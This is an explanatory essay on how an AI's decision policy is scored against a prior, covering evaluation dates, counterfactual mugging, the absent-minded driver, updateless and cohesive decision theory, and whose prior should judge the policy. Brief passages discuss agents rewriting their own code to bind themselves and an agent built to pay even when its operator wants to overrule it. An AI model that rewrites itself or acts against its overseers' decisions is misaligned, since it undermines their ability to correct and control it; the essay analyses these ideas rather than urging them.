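# Choosing the prior by which an AI's policy is judged: before training, at deployment, and across the people affected

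## What it means to score a policy against a prior

In decision theory, a policy is a rule that specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every possible series of observations. A language model that answers questions and operates a computer has a far larger policy than a thermostat, since almost any text can come before its next action. People who have to decide whether to train, release or keep running such a system need to compare policies, but a policy's results depend on the world it operates in. A medical assistant that rarely recommends treatment does well where nearly everyone is healthy and badly in an epidemic. To combine these results into a single score, an evaluator has to weight the result in each possible world by that world's probability. The score then depends on whose probabilities are used and how much that person had learned when they chose them.

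The formal definitions vary little between fields. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, define a "decision rule" as a function from observations to probability distributions over actions. In their example, a doctor sees symptoms and must choose a treatment. How well the treatment works depends only on the disease, but she has to base her choice on the symptoms because those are what she can see. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, consider AI agents that act many times in a row, so their policy maps the whole history of states and actions so far to a distribution over the next action. Below, "policy" always has this sense and never means a law or a company's rules.

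A prior is the probability distribution over how the world may be that someone holds before the evidence in question arrives. The posterior is what the prior turns into after conditioning on that evidence: strike out every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scale up the rest so that the probabilities again sum to one. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average, weighted by probability. With these pieces the value of a policy π is

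V(π) = Σₒ P(o) Σₛ P(s | o) u(π(o), s)

To compute V for a policy π, we first find the expected utility of the action it prescribes for each observation o, averaging u over the hidden states s with the posterior P(s | o). We then multiply each expected utility by the prior probability P(o) and add up the results. If the policy randomises, u is the average over its random choice. The policy with the highest V under the prior is the ex ante optimal policy.

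Suppose a fifth of the patients who come to a clinic have an illness, so the prior is 0.2. A test comes back positive for 90% of the ill (its sensitivity) and negative for 80% of the healthy (its specificity). Treatment is worth +10 to an ill patient and −4 to a healthy one, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. Under the policy "treat if positive", the clinic treats 18 ill patients and 16 healthy ones out of every hundred who come in. The total value is 180 − 64 = 116, or +1.16 per patient.

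### The evaluation date

The 0.2 was somebody's probability at a particular time. For an AI system, the evaluator can use what people knew before training began, what they knew once training had produced a particular model, what they know at deployment, or what the system has observed in use. Marklund and colleagues take their expectation earlier than any of these, before the designer has deliberated about the design, so that it also covers her uncertainty about how to write down her own preferences. The evaluation date is the point in time whose information goes into the score, which need not be the date of the calculation.

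Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, divide regulation into three stages that match these dates fairly well. They model a firm that trains and deploys an automated decision policy, such as a lender's rule for granting credit, overseen by a regulator with somewhat different aims. The regulator can act before training (ex ante), for example by banning certain inputs; between training and deployment (ex interim), for example by running a stress test on the finished model; or after deployment (ex post), for example by looking at who got loans. *Regulating Algorithms* also distinguishes the stage that a rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance, which is the same distinction as between an evaluation date and the day of the calculation.

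Their worked example shows how much a policy's score can depend on when the prior is taken. A lender can adopt a risky credit rule or a conservative one, and the economy will be either high or low. (There is also an imprecise rule that neither side wants.) The regulator values the risky rule at 5 in the high state and −1 in the low state, and the conservative rule at 2 in both. With probability 1/4, the training data show that the low state is certain. Otherwise, the high state has probability 2/3. The risky rule is therefore worth 2 to the regulator before training, either 3 or −1 after training, depending on the data, and either 5 or −1 after deployment.

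Before training, the risky rule and the conservative rule both score 2. After training, one is clearly better, and which one depends on the data. Scoring before and after training still supports the same choices if plans can use the training data. A plan to deploy the risky rule after good data and the conservative rule after bad data scores 2.75 before training, more than either rule alone, and each of those choices is still the better one once the data are in.

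Scoring by outcomes alone goes wrong in a different way. Once every fact is known, there is nothing left to average over, and the realised payoff is a poor guide to whether the policy was a good choice. With probability 1/4, the lender sees promising data, adopts the risky rule with the regulator's full agreement, and then meets the low state. If the regulator punishes every bad outcome severely enough (in the example, by setting the lender's profit to −6), the lender chooses the conservative rule even after good data, and the regulator's payoff falls back to 2. Gillis and colleagues' alternative is to wait for a bad outcome and then ask whether the choice was right given the training data. The audit happens after deployment, but its evaluation date is the end of training. This yields 2.75 minus a quarter of the cost of an audit, because the regulator has to audit in only one case out of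 four.

### Two meanings of "ex ante" and "ex post"

Economists use the same Latin labels for a second question, which concerns groups of people. Given some probabilities, one can average over outcomes for each person first and then combine the people, or combine the people within each outcome first and then average. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to put a facility when the aim is to keep the worst-off person's journey short, and write the two orders as

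ex ante: maxᵢ E[cᵢ]  ex post: E[maxᵢ cᵢ]

where cᵢ is person i's distance from the facility. Let two people live at −1 and +1 on a line, and toss a fair coin to decide whose doorstep gets the facility. Each travels 0 or 2 with equal probability, so each expects to travel 1, and the largest expected cost is 1. However the coin falls, though, somebody travels 2, so the expected largest cost is 2. Building halfway costs 1 on either measure. The first order ranks the coin level with the midpoint, and the second ranks it well behind.

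Both calculations use the same information. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) explicitly gives the evaluator one fixed, fully updated set of probabilities, and the evaluator must still choose whether to take expectations or combine people's utilities first. The order matters once the evaluator gives extra weight to the worst off, but not with a plain sum of utilities, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, as *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) proves in one line.

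The questions are separate, but they can interact. Once the coin has landed, the two people's expected costs are 0 and 2. The largest expected cost has risen from 1 to 2, so an evaluator who wants to minimize it would want to toss again. Fleurbaey records this kind of complaint against egalitarians who look only at expected utilities. The expected largest cost, by contrast, is 2 both before and after the toss.

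Papers also use "interim" in different senses. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, use it for the time after the data have arrived but before the truth is known, and reserve "ex post" for when no uncertainty remains. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* uses "interim" in welfare economics for a stage between the two orders of averaging. From here on, "evaluation date" refers to how much evidence goes into a score, and "updated evaluation" means scoring an action by expected utility after conditioning on what the agent has observed. "Ex ante welfare evaluation" and "ex post welfare evaluation" refer to the order of averaging, and always include the word "welfare". An ex post welfare evaluation involves no hindsight and can be made before anything has happened. In "ex ante optimal policy", however, "ex ante" does refer to the evaluation date.

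### Why the date usually makes no difference

Take a single prior, and surroundings that behave the same way whatever the agent's policy is. Then choosing the best action after each observation produces the ex ante optimal policy. The proof takes two lines:

1. In V(π) = Σₒ P(o) E[u(π(o), s) | o], no weight P(o) depends on π, and the term for o depends on π only through the action π(o).
2. Picking the action with the highest E[u(a, s) | o] for every o therefore makes every term as large as it can be, and with them the sum.

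The converse also holds. If an ex ante optimal policy prescribed an inferior action after some observation of positive probability, replacing that action with a better one would raise V, so the policy would not have been optimal. Lim and Park call this agreement between the dates dynamic consistency and treat it as well known for a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern likewise say that no conflict can arise with a single distribution.

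The argument is longer for agents that act many times. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), the value of a policy at a history is its average value at the histories one step longer, taken over the actions the policy may take and the observations that may follow. We can find an optimal policy by starting at the last step, choosing the best action after every history, then moving back a step and repeating. For utilities that come from a reward function, a policy is optimal exactly when it satisfies the resulting equation at every history that can occur.

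At the clinic, a positive result raises the probability of illness from 0.2 to 0.18/0.34, about 0.53, and treatment is worth about +3.41. After a negative result, the probability is 0.02/0.66, about 0.03, and treatment is worth about −3.58. A doctor who reasons only after seeing the result therefore treats patients who test positive and doesn't treat those who test negative, which is the policy that scored best beforehand. Multiplying 3.41 by the 0.34 probability of a positive result gives that policy's earlier score of 1.16.

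Now suppose the clinic offers the same test to the general population, where the prior is 0.02.

| Policy | Score with prior 0.2 | Score with prior 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat if positive | +1.16 | −0.604 |
| Treat if negative | −2.36 | −3.116 |
| Treat everybody | −1.2 | −3.72 |

"Treat if positive" drops to −0.604, and the best policy at both dates is to treat nobody. Even after a positive result, the probability of illness is only about 0.08, well below the 2/7 at which treatment becomes worthwhile. The best policy therefore changed with the prior but did not depend on the date in either population.

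Changing the prior does not always change which policy is best. If p is the prior probability of illness, "treat if positive" scores 9.8p − 0.8 and is the best of the four policies for every p between about 0.08 and 0.76. Two doctors who put the probability at 0.1 and 0.7 would therefore choose the same policy. It is worth working out these thresholds before arguing about a prior.

### Conditions under which the date matters

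The first line of the proof assumes that P(o) is the same for every policy. This assumption fails in Newcomb-like problems, where the agent's surroundings depend on its policy, for instance because someone has predicted it. One example is counterfactual mugging, where a predictor rewards only agents who would pay up after losing a coin toss. The best policy before the toss then calls for an action that is no longer best after a loss. Standard reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, assumes there is no such dependence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn the values of actions may fail to reach the optimal policy when the dependence is present. The dependence can also arise without a predictor. In forward guidance, a central bank announces its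 future conduct to shape people's expectations. According to *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), the plan that was best at the outset stops being best once private-sector expectations have responded to it, and a policymaker who optimises again at that point will depart from the announcement.

The evaluator also has to use one prior at both dates and revise it by conditioning. Suppose the doctor plans using the test's true error rates but ignores a positive result when it arrives, leaving her probability at 0.2. She planned to treat but now declines, because treatment at 0.2 is worth −1.2. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that, for an agent who maximises expected utility at both dates, the plan and the later choice agree in every decision problem if and only if the agent can be described as a Bayesian with some view of how the signals arise. That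 view may be wrong, so a doctor who distrusts the laboratory to the same degree throughout is consistent over time but may still make bad decisions. Agreement is also no longer guaranteed when the evaluator uses a whole set of priors, or when the prior before the evidence and the one behind the later judgement belong to different parties. If an observation had prior probability zero, its term in the sum is zero whatever the agent does there, so the ex ante score can't be used to compare responses to it.

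The agent must also be free to choose its action after one observation without affecting what it may do after another. Lim and Park require that any two available rules can be combined into a third, which follows one rule after some observations and the other after the rest. If the clinic can't act on test results and must treat everybody or nobody, the better policy beforehand is to treat nobody, which scores 0, against −1.2 for treating everybody. Yet a doctor whose patient tests positive would still prefer to treat, by 3.41. Finally, V is an expectation of a single utility function. The largest expected journey in the facility example is not, which is why the result of the coin toss was enough to change which option was best by that measure.

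## Deciding whether to judge before or after the evidence

The usual example of a conflict between the two dates is counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor who can work out what the agent would do tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for 100. On heads, she gives it 10,000, but only if it would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules, will play once, and has just seen the coin land tails.

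| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Score before the toss | Score after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin is fair under either policy, so the proof that judging before or after the evidence gives the same result fails here only because the payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails. An agent that chooses its best action after seeing tails ignores this effect.

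The predictor only has to be right slightly more than half the time. If she predicts correctly with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 before the toss and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505. The size of the demand matters more to most people's intuitions. If a perfect predictor asks for 9,000, the policy of paying is still worth +500 before the toss, but anyone who defends it has to defend handing over 9,000 after the toss and getting nothing in return.

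### The absent-minded driver

The dates can also seem to disagree when nobody is predicting anything. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel (1). He can't tell the two junctions apart or remember whether he has already passed one. His policy is therefore a single number p, the probability that he continues when he reaches a junction, and its score is

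V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always exiting scores 0, always continuing scores 1, and tossing a fair coin at each junction scores 1.25. The best policy continues with probability 2/3 and scores 4/3.

Now he reaches a junction. This is no surprise, since he knew he would reach one. Under his plan he always passes through the first junction and gets to the second two times out of three, so he gives probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. He then asks which p would be best from here on:

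0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

His original plan of continuing with probability 2/3 scores 1.6 on this measure, and continuing with probability 1/3 scores 1.8, so he seems to have a reason to exit more often than he planned. But a driver who used 1/3 at every junction would average only 1 per trip, against 4/3 for the plan he made in the bar. The only policy he would not want to change when he reconsiders in this way is continuing with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19 per trip.

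Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a calculation in which the driver chooses only what to do at this junction and takes his behaviour at the other one as given. If he exits, he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is his expected payoff from the second junction if he continues there with probability 2/3. The two are equal, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. They prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test in any problem of this kind. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, concluded that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but that there is no paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein were less sure. They called commitment to the ex ante optimal policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but thought that both calculations at the junction had some appeal and that neither was right in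 every case. Their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), explains that they had meant to criticise the model economists commonly use for forgetful decision-makers.

The agreement also depends on assigning probability 0.6 to being at the first junction. Some people would count differently. With probability 1/3 the driver exits at once and sees only the first junction, and with probability 2/3 he sees both, so they split that 2/3 evenly between the two junctions and get a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 for the first. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver should continue for certain, but doing so scores only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that this way of counting also exposes him to a losing series of bets. In their example, a fair coin sends him down a road with one junction or a road with two, and at each junction somebody offers him a bet that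 pays 1.1 if he is on the short road and costs 1 otherwise. Counting this way, he gives the short road probability 1/2 and accepts every time, so he wins 1.1 half the time and loses 2 the other half, an average loss of 0.45. They still declined to say which way of counting was correct.

### The case for keeping to the prior

The best-known defence of the earlier date is updateless decision theory. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to put themselves in the place of an AI's decision algorithm. It has its own source code and a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must choose an output string Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact version of the theory as it later developed. Let f be a mapping from every possible input to an output, and E a complete way that events might go. The algorithm calculates

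EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over every E, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the assumption that it implements f. It finds the f with the highest total before it looks at its input, and then returns whatever that f prescribes for X. At no point does it condition M on X. In counterfactual mugging, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* sets it out, the heads branch and the tails branch keep equal weight even after the agent learns which one it is in.

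The theory has to rank whole mappings from inputs to outputs, because choosing the output for each input separately can lead to a worse result. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed and offers a choice of 10 or 20, but pays nothing unless the agent would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If the agent expects that it would take 10 in the other case, then 10 is the better choice in this one. An algorithm that works input by input can therefore settle on 10 for both, while one that compares mappings always takes 20.

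An updateless agent still learns. The input to f includes everything the agent has observed, and the agent uses an observation whenever the best mapping does. In the clinic example, an updateless doctor treats patients who test positive, as an ordinary doctor does. She acts differently only when someone else's behaviour depends on her policy, as the predictor's does.

The main attraction of judging before the evidence is dynamic consistency. A dynamically consistent agent never has to guard against its own later choices, and it can't lose by finding something out. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which finding something out does lead to a loss. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each bet,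 an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An evidential decision theorist, who treats her own act as evidence about how things stand, bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because a winning bet then pays 2 instead of 1 and a losing bet loses 1 instead of 2. Over ten games she expects to lose 7. If she had chosen a policy before the predictor spoke, she would have bet on the Yankees every time and expected to gain 7.

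A causal decision theorist, who counts only what her act brings about, ignores the predictor and also bets on the Yankees. She fares worse in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put 1,000,000 in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she foresaw that the agent would also take an open box containing 1,000. The causal decision theorist takes both, since her choice can't change what is already in the closed box, and nearly always leaves with 1,000. If both boxes are transparent, the evidential decision theorist also takes both and leaves with 1,000. Someone whose policy is to take one box whatever she sees will usually find the million. Meacham concludes that neither theory is always self-recommending, because in some problems each ranks another way of choosing above its own.

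This gives an agent a reason to change itself. Before the toss in counterfactual mugging, an agent that expects to refuse would gain 4,950 on average from a device that forced it to pay. A program that can edit its own code has such a device, but how it would use it depends on when it gets the chance. The table assumes that the agent doesn't suspect it is the predictor's simulation, and that the evidential agent sees its choice as evidence of what the predictor will find.

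| When the agent can bind itself | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines it | Binds itself to pay | Binds itself to pay |
| After the examination, before it sees the coin | Declines | Binds itself to pay |
| After tails | Declines | Declines |

In the middle row, the causal agent reasons that the predictor already has her information, so a promise to pay would cost 50 on average and bring in nothing. If it rewrites itself, it will pay predictors who examine it after the rewrite and refuse those who examined it before. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point about a predictor who relies on the agent's genes, where any date after birth is too late for a causal agent. A causal evaluator who judges a policy "before the evidence" must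 therefore also specify whether the prediction comes before or after the date of judgment. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining the ex ante score evidentially, so that the predictor's behaviour varies with the policy regardless of when she gathered her information.

### The case for updating

After tails, the agent has the 100, and could have had the 10,000 only if the coin had landed heads. If it cares about what actually happens and knows the coin didn't land heads, giving the heads branch half the weight looks like a factual mistake. It would also be odd to handle ordinary information this way, for example if a doctor treated a patient she knew was healthy just because he might have been ill.

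Defenders of the fixed prior reply that agents who follow it end up richer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour depends on how well the agent does by it. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of their theory, grants that nearly everyone who takes one of the transparent boxes walks away with a million. It still counts them as irrational, because each of them could see both boxes and left 1,000 behind. Someone may benefit from being disposed to do something even if doing it isn't sensible. Meacham finds causal theorists' standard version of this reply consistent but unsatisfying, since it shows only that their theory agrees with itself.

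*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a more conciliatory position. It still recommends paying, but as a way to cooperate with one's past self, which is a reason from outside decision theory. On this view, it makes sense to bind oneself before the toss, and paying afterward honors a commitment one would have made, so someone who feels no loyalty to their past self has no reason to pay.

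Meacham's paper is largely about whether letting agents bind themselves can rescue the standard decision theories. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that when a decision theory leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves, the fault lies in the agents' situation. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The value of each piece to her equals its size, and she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many. Taking each piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the rest, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number and keep nearly the whole apple.

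Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle and rejects it. An agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and a theory's good advice there does nothing to excuse its bad advice here. The excuse would work if every theory failed agents who can't bind themselves, but he constructs one that doesn't. His "cohesive" decision theory scores each comprehensive strategy, meaning a rule that picks an act for every decision problem the agent might face, by

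CoEU(strategy) = Σ ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds, ic is the agent's initial probability for w if she follows the strategy, and iu is her initial utility function. She then performs whatever act the best strategy prescribes in her present situation. She needs no willpower and no earlier promise, because the theory tells her to do now what she would have bound herself to do. This is close to updateless decision theory, although Dai's agent also sees itself as an algorithm and can be uncertain about mathematics, including what its own algorithm will output.

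The obvious objection is that reasonable people act on what they believe now. Meacham thinks this is hard to argue for rather than just assert. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the objection is circular, and if it means what the cohesive theory recommends, an agent who follows that theory is already reasonable. He would accept the theory to the extent that it gives intuitively correct verdicts. That seems fair, but it leaves him with little to say to someone whose firmest intuition is that one shouldn't pay after tails.

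He has more trouble with the word "initial". Taken literally, it refers to the probabilities the agent happened to start with, and he admits that giving these such authority seems arbitrary. He prefers ur-priors, the probabilities an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians think they can differ between people. For an agent who no longer knows her initial probabilities, he offers a variant that averages over what she now thinks they might have been.

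A fixed prior is weakest in practice here, because its verdicts are only as good as the prior. Suppose a stranger says that the coin came up tails and asks for 100. Beforehand, the agent gave probability h to his being an honest predictor who pays 10,000 on heads to those who would pay on tails, and probability k to his being one who pays 10,000 on heads to those who would refuse. Paying has an expected value of 5,000h − 50 and refusing has an expected value of 5,000k, so the agent should pay only if h exceeds k by more than 0.01. Two updateless agents who disagree slightly about strangers will therefore act differently, and each can respond to what the stranger does now only in ways its own prior approved in advance. An agent whose prior already includes the result of the toss refuses to pay. Meacham notes the same effect in Newcomb's problem, where an agent whose initial probabilities already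 encode the contents of both boxes takes both.

Judged by its own prior, an agent with a fixed prior can never do worse than one that updates, because the policies it can choose from include "condition on everything and then do what looks best". But if the prior is badly wrong about how other agents respond to policies, the agent will confidently choose a policy that does badly, and evidence of this will change its behaviour only where the prior allowed for that possibility. Letting actions depend on new information makes it possible to respond well to what others do, but it can also let others steer the agent by controlling what it sees. The prior determines how much dependence to allow, and no single rule settles this for all priors. An agent can also be updateless about some kinds of information and not others, which gives a range of positions between the two extremes.

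The date is even harder to set when the agent is uncertain about mathematics. The predictor could replace the coin with the parity of the trillionth digit of π, which the agent has not worked out. An agent that fixes its prior now gives even and odd equal weight and plans to pay. An agent that first calculates the digit, and finds that it is the one on which it has to pay, plans to refuse, even though both agents have seen the same evidence. A fixed prior therefore needs a date for the agent's reasoning as well as for its observations. Agents that try to exploit this by committing before they have thought enter "commitment races".

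### Reaching the ex ante optimal policy after updating

Cooper and colleagues look for a way that an agent can keep updating and still arrive at the policy that was best beforehand. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might simulate the agent to see what it chooses, so an agent facing the boxes can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation, it should take one box even by causal reasoning. Taking one box puts a million in the closed box if the agent is simulated and costs it 1,000 if it is real, an average gain of 499,500.

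The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates the agent seeing tails and being asked to pay. An agent that has just been asked is then equally likely to be the real one after tails or the simulated one after heads. Paying causes a loss of 100 in the first case and a gain of 10,000 in the second. The average is a gain of 4,950, the same as the expected gain before the toss. On this view, an agent that refuses has updated too far, because an agent that sees tails may be the simulated one, in which case the coin landed heads.

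How the agent divides its probability between such positions matters. Philosophers call these self-locating beliefs, since they concern where in the world one is. Cooper and colleagues use a rule called Generalised Thirding, which makes the probability of being in a position proportional to the expected number of times the position occurs. The absent-minded driver's 0.6 came from this rule. Thirding and its rival, halfing, give different answers when a predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and on heads decides at random whether to fill the closed box, so that she is right only 75% of the time. There is always one real agent, and half the time there is also a simulated one, so thirding gives probability 1/3 to being simulated. Halfing keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and splits it equally between the real and simulated agents, which gives 1/4.

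With a million in the closed box, both rules favor taking one box, but they lead to different choices if the prize is only 2,500. Beforehand, taking one box has an expected value of 0.75 × 2,500 = 1,875, and taking both has an expected value of 0.25 × 2,500 + 1,000 = 1,625. The causal gain from taking one box is 2,500/3 − 2,000/3, or about +167, under thirding and 625 − 750 = −125 under halfing. A causal agent that halves therefore takes both boxes, although the best policy beforehand was to take one.

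Many predictors don't run simulations, so Cooper and colleagues describe the agent's surroundings by a dependence function, which gives the behaviour of each predictor or similar agent as a function of the agent's policy. They define a broader rule called Generalised Generalised Thirding, under which the agent gives some probability to "being" each thing that depends on it, with more weight on things whose behaviour shifts faster when its policy shifts. They prove that if the dependence function is differentiable, so that small changes in policy have smoothly varying effects, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with causal decision theory under these beliefs. That is, an agent that expects to follow the policy sees no gain from choosing differently at the position where it finds itself.

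Compatibility is a weaker property than it may sound, and one of their own examples shows how much weaker. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and her silence counts only if she keeps it both times. Dorothea gains 2 by testifying, and 3 if Theodora stays silent both times. She thinks that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will do so on each occasion with probability

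F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

so her score is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Dorothea can picture Theodora as consulting three simulated Dorotheas on each occasion and following the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and she gives probability 6/7 to being simulated.

| Probability that Dorothea stays silent | Compatible? | Score beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
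| about 0.36 | Yes | 1.68, the lowest possible |
| about 0.88 | Yes | 2.19, the highest possible |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

A causal reasoner with these beliefs could settle on the best policy, on always testifying, or on the worst policy. If Dorothea expects always to testify, she expects the other simulated copies to testify too. One silent copy can't change a majority of three, so silence gains her nothing. At 0.36, the gain from silence when she is simulated equals its cost when she is real. These results follow from the general theorem that a policy is compatible exactly when its ex ante score doesn't rise as the agent moves slightly towards any single action. That condition holds at the highest point of a curve, but also at a flat lowest point and at some end points. In the example with 10 and 20, choosing 10 after both results is also compatible, because changing only one choice breaks the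 match.

Sometimes the best policy is the only compatible one, as with the absent-minded driver's 2/3 and with constant silence in a second version of Dorothea's problem, where Theodora's behaviour follows a different curve. But in general, an agent needs another way to choose among compatible policies. If it picks the one with the highest score under its prior, it is using the ex ante standard, and its self-locating beliefs only explain why it won't want to deviate later.

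The theorem also doesn't apply if a dependence function jumps, as it does when a predictor rewards only agents who are certain to take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, the single best policy is incompatible with every theory of self-locating beliefs that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some probability to exact copies of the agent and none to situations that can't occur. Their results also require the agent and whatever depends on it to randomise independently on each occasion. Finally, the agent must be willing to think it might be something whose observations differ from its own, because otherwise twins in differently coloured shoes would lose the benefit of reasoning alike.

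### What is rational, what to build and what agents will become

People who argue about whether to judge before or after the evidence are often answering different questions. One question is which act is rational for an agent that has seen tails. The two sides do disagree on this, and the examples don't settle it, because each side can explain the other's winnings or losses in its own terms. Cooper and colleagues narrow the disagreement somewhat. If the agent may well be a simulation, even someone who insists on updating has a reason to pay.

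A person designing an agent faces a different and easier question, because she has not seen the result of the coin toss. If she shares the agent's prior and utilities, she maximizes expected utility at the time of design by building an agent that pays, even if she believes that paying after tails is irrational. She does need to be confident that the prior is sound and that others will respond to the agent's policy. If nobody can predict the agent better than chance, building it to pay only loses money. She should also expect that whoever is in charge of the agent after tails will want to overrule it.

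What agents will actually become has to be predicted. Only agents that can rewrite themselves have an incentive to do so, and a causal agent would stop short of the fully updateless policy. Competition can favour either kind of agent. An agent that relies entirely on its prior does very well where the prior is right but may not survive where it is wrong. One that always updates avoids the worst of these errors, but others who can predict it may gradually take its resources. What a trained system becomes also depends heavily on which kind of behaviour its training rewarded.

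## Deciding whose beliefs the prior expresses

People who have seen the same evidence by the same date can still disagree, so fixing an evaluation date doesn't settle the prior. For an AI system, the probabilities could come from four sources. The designer builds the system and decides whether to release it. The agent is the system itself, which may use probabilities programmed into it or acquired in training. The principal is the person or group the system acts for. A third party, such as an auditor or a regulator, may also have to judge the system.

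Suppose a company sells the clinic an assistant that decides whom to treat. The company's prior probability that a patient is ill is 0.2, the assistant's is 0.9, the clinic director's is 0.1, and an auditor's is 0.05. They agree about the test and about what treatment is worth, but they score the policies differently.

| Whose prior | Probability of illness | Treat everybody | Treat if positive | Treat nobody |
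|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 0.2 | −1.2 | +1.16 | 0 |
| Agent | 0.9 | +8.6 | +8.02 | 0 |
| Principal | 0.1 | −2.6 | +0.18 | 0 |
| Auditor | 0.05 | −3.3 | −0.31 | 0 |

The assistant treats everybody because that policy scores best under the assistant's own prior. The company and the director would rather it treated only patients who test positive, and the auditor would rather it treated nobody.

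### The agent's own prior

Theoretical work on AI often takes the prior to be the agent's initial uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues think this is a mistake when the aim is to evaluate the agent. A prior that the designer gives the agent is part of the algorithm that produces the policy, so the evaluator has to assess that prior and can't also use it as the standard for the assessment.

The table shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let π_q be the policy that is best under an installed prior q, and let V_p(π) be the score of a policy π under an evaluator's prior p. By definition, V_q(π_q) is at least as high as V_q(π) for every policy π, however absurd q is, so scoring π_q by q can't reveal that q is a bad prior. If an engineer raised the assistant's prior from 0.9 to 1, the assistant would still treat everybody and its score by its own prior would rise from 8.6 to 10, but no patient would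 be better off. By the company's prior, the assistant scores −1.2 where it could have scored +1.16, so the installed prior lowers the score by 2.36 per patient.

Statisticians who design experiments also distinguish two priors, which Tarek (2026), in *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design*, calls the designer's prior and the modeler's prior. The designer uses one to decide which data are worth collecting, and the modeler uses the other to interpret the data. In Tarek's example, a teacher who knows the true parameters of a model plans an experiment for a student who doesn't. The teacher uses their own model of the world to predict the data from each possible experiment, and the student's model to work out how far those data would move the student's beliefs from the prior the student always starts with.

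If both priors are the same, a common measure of an experiment's worth is its expected information gain, which is the average fall in uncertainty about the parameters. Tarek warns that this is guaranteed not to be negative only when the average is taken over the data that the prior itself predicts. Suppose an assistant at the clinic has a prior of 0.02 that a patient is ill. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.14 bits (a fair coin toss has 1 bit), and it expects the test to reduce this to 0.11. If half the patients are ill, positive results are far more common than it expects, and its uncertainty after the test averages 0.24 bits. The assistant should become less sure in that population, although it expected the test to make it more sure.

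Knowing the agent's prior still helps an evaluator predict what the agent will do and tell whether a bad decision came from bad beliefs or bad reasoning. The agent also has to act on some beliefs, and the argument about yardsticks doesn't determine which ones it should use.

### The designer's prior

Marklund and colleagues let the prior express the designer's uncertainty instead. Their formula for performance, with slightly simplified notation, is

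V(agent) = E[ E[ R*(H) | P*, S₀, r*, π ] ]

P* gives the probability that one state of the world follows another under each action, and separately when nobody deploys the agent. S₀ is the state of the world when the agent becomes available, and r* is the designer's true reward function. H is the sequence of states that results when the agent follows policy π, and R*(H) is its total reward, Σₜ γᵗ r*(Sₜ₊₁), where γ is a discount factor below 1. The inner expectation holds the world, the preferences and the policy fixed and averages only over chance events. The outer expectation averages over everything the designer was unsure of, including which policy her work would produce.

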